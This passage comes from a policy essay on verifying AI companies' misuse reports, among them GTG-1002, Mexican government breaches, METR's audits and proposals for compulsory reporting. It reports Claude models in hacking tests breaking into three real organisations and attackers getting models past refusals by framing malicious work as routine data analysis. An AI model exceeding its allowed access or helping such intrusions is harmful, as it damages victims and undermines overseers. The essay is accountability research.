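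The files also raise a question about OpenAI's account. OpenAI said its models had refused the hacker's attempts to use them in ways that broke its rules. But Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written it up in Spanish. Check Point Research adds that the hacker used this output to set Claude's next tasks. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but accepted data analysis that looked routine. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's statement would not have learned that its models had helped.

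The bans may not have ended the activity, either. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the server that Oasis Security examined as part of a cluster of hacking activity. It traces the cluster to a second server with security certificates dated April and June 2026, months after the bans. More than one person may be behind the cluster. Outsiders could follow it only because they had something to search for.

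Anthropic has itself reported failures of this kind. After it banned accounts behind a service that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude, the operator returned within days. Anthropic also said a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The Next Web noted that the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not affect it. Such admissions make Anthropic's other claims of disruption somewhat easier to believe, though they also show that an operation can continue after Anthropic reports disrupting it.

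The attacker in the Mexican case was careless, and few cases will leave such complete evidence. Check Point Research found that every operation in its digest came to light through an attacker's mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Outsiders will therefore mostly be able to check reports about careless attackers, because only the AI companies, if anyone, will see the careful ones.

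### When a second source is only an echo

MITRE's entry on GTG-1002 in its ATT&CK catalogue echoes Anthropic's account, and MITRE seems to have worked only from what Anthropic had published. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later paper by three Anthropic researchers, credited GTG-1002 with 30 techniques from the catalogue, including logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and archiving stolen data. MITRE's entry lists none of these three, though someone with the logs or a victim's records would probably have found them.

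The entry could not have confirmed the most disputed claim in any case. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no number for an AI that runs an attack by itself.

MITRE lists the Mexican breaches in the same format as GTG-1002. MITRE ATT&CK's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* records that the attacker had Claude Code run malicious commands on five servers that control network logins. The wording of the two listings doesn't show that outsiders had recovered files in the Mexican case but had only a company's summary for GTG-1002. Other catalogues add even less. For example, the summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is labelled as AI-generated.

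As with GTG-1002, press coverage was somewhat less precise than Anthropic's report. CyberScoop wrote that the Russian campaign "hit more than 20 government and defense organizations", but Anthropic's count included organisations that the attackers had only scouted or mentioned in their plans.

### Why the AI's role is hardest to check

The accounts differ in how much they offer an outsider, but none lets the public see for itself how much the AI did:

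| Account | Indicators published | Evidence from elsewhere | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | None | None from a named victim | Prompts, targets' names, how it measured Claude's share |
| Anthropic's report, September 2026 | Domains, internet addresses and app names, depending on the case | Microsoft on the hotel attacks; All Eyes on Wagner on the radio station | Most conversations and most victims' names |
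| Microsoft on CaptiveCrunch, July 2026 | Domains, internet addresses and file fingerprints | ReliaQuest on part of the campaign | Which AI models the group used and how Microsoft knew |
| OpenAI's statement on Mexico, February 2026 | None | Files from the attacker's server | Which requests its models refused |

Victims' records can rarely settle that question. The Mexican case was an exception only because the attacker left the conversations where others could find them.

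Anthropic's largest body of evidence on how attackers use AI has the same limitation. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding measures of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002 scored 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

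The authors acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the 832 may not be typical of all the accounts Anthropic banned. The ranking barely changed when they left out their ratings of technical skill (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). But the other ratings came largely from Anthropic's own classifiers and investigators, and the data are anonymous, so outsiders cannot rescore an account.

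Some of the findings are less alarming than the headline trend. In the study, 69 percent of the accounts used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network already entered. GTG-1002 was therefore far from typical. Verizon included some of the study's results in its annual report on data breaches but did not add separate evidence for them.

Uplift is harder still to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. Anthropic wrote in September that attackers had run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one biological case, it estimated that Claude had given a bird flu researcher mainly clerical help. Outsiders have little chance of checking that estimate because Anthropic withheld the conversations and the names of the institution and country.

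Even complete logs would show only what an attacker asked for and received, not how far the same person would have got with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. Dragos had hundreds of the Mexican attacker's files, but its conclusion that AI had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours was still an expert's estimate.

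## The case for compulsory reporting and independent audit

Usage logs could settle many of the disputed claims, but they also contain private conversations, stolen data and working attack methods, so there is good reason not to publish them in full. Instead, someone with a right of access could read them and tell the public what they found. Congress can compel companies to produce documents, and it took up the GTG-1002 report within two weeks.

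### What Congress asked

In its letter inviting Dario Amodei to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) first attributed the claims about the incident to Anthropic, but then wrote that the incident "demonstrates" what a state-sponsored group can do with American AI. The committee asked for testimony but no documents. Logan Graham appeared for the company.

At the hearing on 17 December 2025, no member asked for logs, indicators, the names of the targets or the method behind the 80 to 90 percent figure. The only written question Graham received afterwards was about quantum computing. Yet Graham had described the figure in two ways, as the share of "the work that previously required humans to do" in the opening statement and as the share of the campaign's tasks in the written testimony. These could differ a lot, because a count of tasks gives a one-minute task the same weight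 as a week-long one.

Some members did ask about the government's part in the case. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's published record, Dale Strong asked how much of such incidents the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency, CISA, could see, and Graham did not know. Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. So the hearing did not establish which authorities Anthropic had worked with, or whether any of them had checked its findings.

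Testimony at the hearing also attributed to Anthropic at least one claim it had not made. Michael Coates, a security investor and fellow witness, cited Anthropic's report when describing an attack on "multiple targets across the United States", but the company had not said how many of the targets were American.

Graham's oath does little to test an estimate that Graham called preliminary, or a percentage whose definition nobody asked for.

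In a letter released by Senator Hassan's office (2025), Senators Hassan and Ernst asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the group had attacked American agencies or contractors. The letter overstated Claude's independence, but answers from the government's own records could have corroborated the activity and perhaps the harm. The senators requested a reply by 9 January 2026, and none appears to be public.

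Representative Greg Casar and 21 colleagues in Congress did ask Anthropic for logs in August 2026, but about a different matter. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into three real organisations. They asked in a letter that the company release the logs publicly and answer 17 questions (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic replied without releasing the logs. Casar (2026) then said that without them, the company's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-ins was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

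Because these logs came from tests, customers' privacy was a weaker reason to withhold them than it would be for the GTG-1002 logs, though releasing them might have exposed the organisations that Claude broke into. Individual members of Congress can only ask for logs unless a committee issues a subpoena.

### What the law would have required

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed GTG-1002 to the public about two months after detecting it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, credited Anthropic with regular misuse reports but found no published framework for reporting serious incidents.

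Three laws now require AI developers to report some incidents to governments, but only the European one applied in September 2025:

| Law | In force | Would GTG-1002 count? | Deadline and recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Almost certainly not | 15 days; state Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours; state government | Annual report by a state office |
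| EU AI Act and its code of practice | From August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Possibly | Five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach; EU AI Office | Nothing automatically |

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The part of the definition closest to GTG-1002 covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Anthropic described a handful of thefts and human approval at each major stage, so the case appears to meet neither condition. Under the oversight condition, even an attack that did enormous damage could fall outside this part of the law if a person had approved each step.

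New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included unauthorised use of a model if that use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have argued that GTG-1002 met this definition. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's.

The EU's law is the most likely of the three to cover the case. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Espionage does not fit neatly into these categories, though a large theft of Europeans' personal data might qualify. The code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, mentions cyberattacks in its reporting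 deadlines, but it is unclear whether that covers a customer's attack on someone else. Outsiders also don't know whether any of the 30 targets were European.

Even a law that clearly covered GTG-1002 would not by itself make Anthropic's account more reliable, because a company could send the regulator the same unchecked summary it gives the public. The EU's law goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents and fine a company for misleading answers. The Commission could use those powers to check the claims in a misuse report, but it would have no duty to publish what it found.

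Victims have reporting duties too. American securities rules in force in September 2025 required listed companies to disclose a cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Because a victim has its own evidence, its filing could corroborate the harm. But a theft that mattered to an intelligence service might not matter to investors, so the lack of a filing mentioning GTG-1002 is weak evidence that nothing happened.

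### Who would check the logs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for outside checking. It would give independent auditors access to confidential material so they can verify AI companies' safety and security claims, and it lists intentional misuse among the four kinds of risk that audits should cover. The audits would mainly assess whether a company's safeguards and decisions are sound. Amodei's call for mandatory audits is similarly general. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed a routine audit specifically of misuse reports, though Brundage and colleagues' plan could easily include one.

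Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of four levels, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit in 2026 could therefore catch mistakes and exaggeration in a misuse report, but probably not determined fabrication.

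METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest precedent for independent audit. The reports cover dangers from Anthropic's own models, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

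This is good evidence that a reviewer who sees more can reach a less flattering view. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Someone who checked GTG-1002 the same way could learn what the company had left out of its public account, but not whether its investigators had interpreted the logs correctly.

An earlier METR review found that Anthropic had made a small error in its February 2026 risk report, counting one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of evidence from other sources, and judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Readers of a misuse report have no way to find a similar error in the 80 to 90 percent figure.

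Anthropic has since given METR much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and that evaluators would examine the evidence instead. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers had received company laptops and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic had given up its right to veto their publications. Anthropic can still require them to remove some kinds of information, including customer data.

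METR's first results under closer access were mixed for the public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers knew how much was missing but had to trust METR's judgement.

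### What an auditor could establish

An audit of the GTG-1002 report could be fairly small. The auditor would start by reading a random sample of sessions from the banned accounts to check whether they show attacks on real organisations and whether Anthropic interpreted the sessions sensibly.

To check the autonomy share, the auditor would need Anthropic to state its counting rule and would then apply that rule to the sample. If Claude had taken 85 percent of 400 randomly chosen actions without a person directing the step, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence would be 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to support or reject a claim of 80 to 90 percent. The auditor would need a larger sample if the actions were clustered in a few sessions, because actions within a session tend to be alike.

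The auditor could then repeat the count by other measures, such as time or commands per prompt, and publish all the results. Readers could see how much the figure depends on the counting rule, and attackers would learn nothing useful. The logs would still not include the work of building the framework.

To assess the harm, the auditor would read Anthropic's notices to the victims and ask the recipients, in confidence, whether they had found the intruders and what was missing. The auditor could then replace Anthropic's "handful" of successful intrusions with a number. The auditor could also compare the dates of the notices and account bans with the date of the last malicious activity to see how quickly Anthropic acted, and look for new accounts that used the same network after the bans.

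It would be worth sampling accounts that Anthropic banned but never wrote about, too, to see whether the published cases are typical.

An auditor of AI logs might not be good at attribution, which could be left to a separate body. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study commissioned by Microsoft, proposed a global consortium of technical experts and academics, independent of governments, to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Such a group could test the claimed overlap between GTG-1002 and earlier Chinese operations, but it would lack secret intelligence and would need Anthropic's cooperation to begin.

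The American government tried something similar with its Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, which investigated a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service. The board found in 2024 that Microsoft had publicly given a likely cause of the break-in that it could not support, and had taken months to correct the statement. Outside investigators thus exposed an important error in an experienced company's account of its own breach. However, the board could not compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

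### Objections

Privacy is a serious difficulty because auditors would read conversations that users expected to be private. Anthropic might have banned some of those users by mistake, and the logs might hold personal data stolen from victims. But the company's own investigators already read this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements, or having AI summarise what auditors should not see directly. These precautions would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it. Every prompt in a misuse case is also arguably customer data, so if Anthropic interpreted its right to remove such data broadly, it could remove nearly all the evidence from an auditor's report before publication.

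Reporting could also warn attackers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 operation, and a public notice on the third day might have prompted the group to hide evidence. A confidential report to a regulator, with a public version later, would mostly avoid this. Confidentiality would also protect victims, who might otherwise stop cooperating with investigators for fear of publicity. However, the public would then depend on the regulator to publish the report eventually.

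The cost of auditing one report should be modest for a company of Anthropic's size, though a small developer might struggle to pay it. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would help. The effect on incentives worries me less than the cost, but only if reporting is compulsory as well as audit. A company that faces an audit whenever it publishes a misuse report, but has no duty to publish one, can avoid the audit by not publishing.

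Independence is probably the hardest problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence against the suspicion that it will approve whatever it is shown. These disagreements do not address Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic set the terms of access and has changed them from one review to the next.

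Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine. A legal right of access would address Gyges's objection more directly, because the company could not withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

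Giving the job to a government agency would not guarantee that the public heard the results. Graham urged Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government. Six months later, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. A law that gave auditors access to the logs would also have to protect their right to publish.
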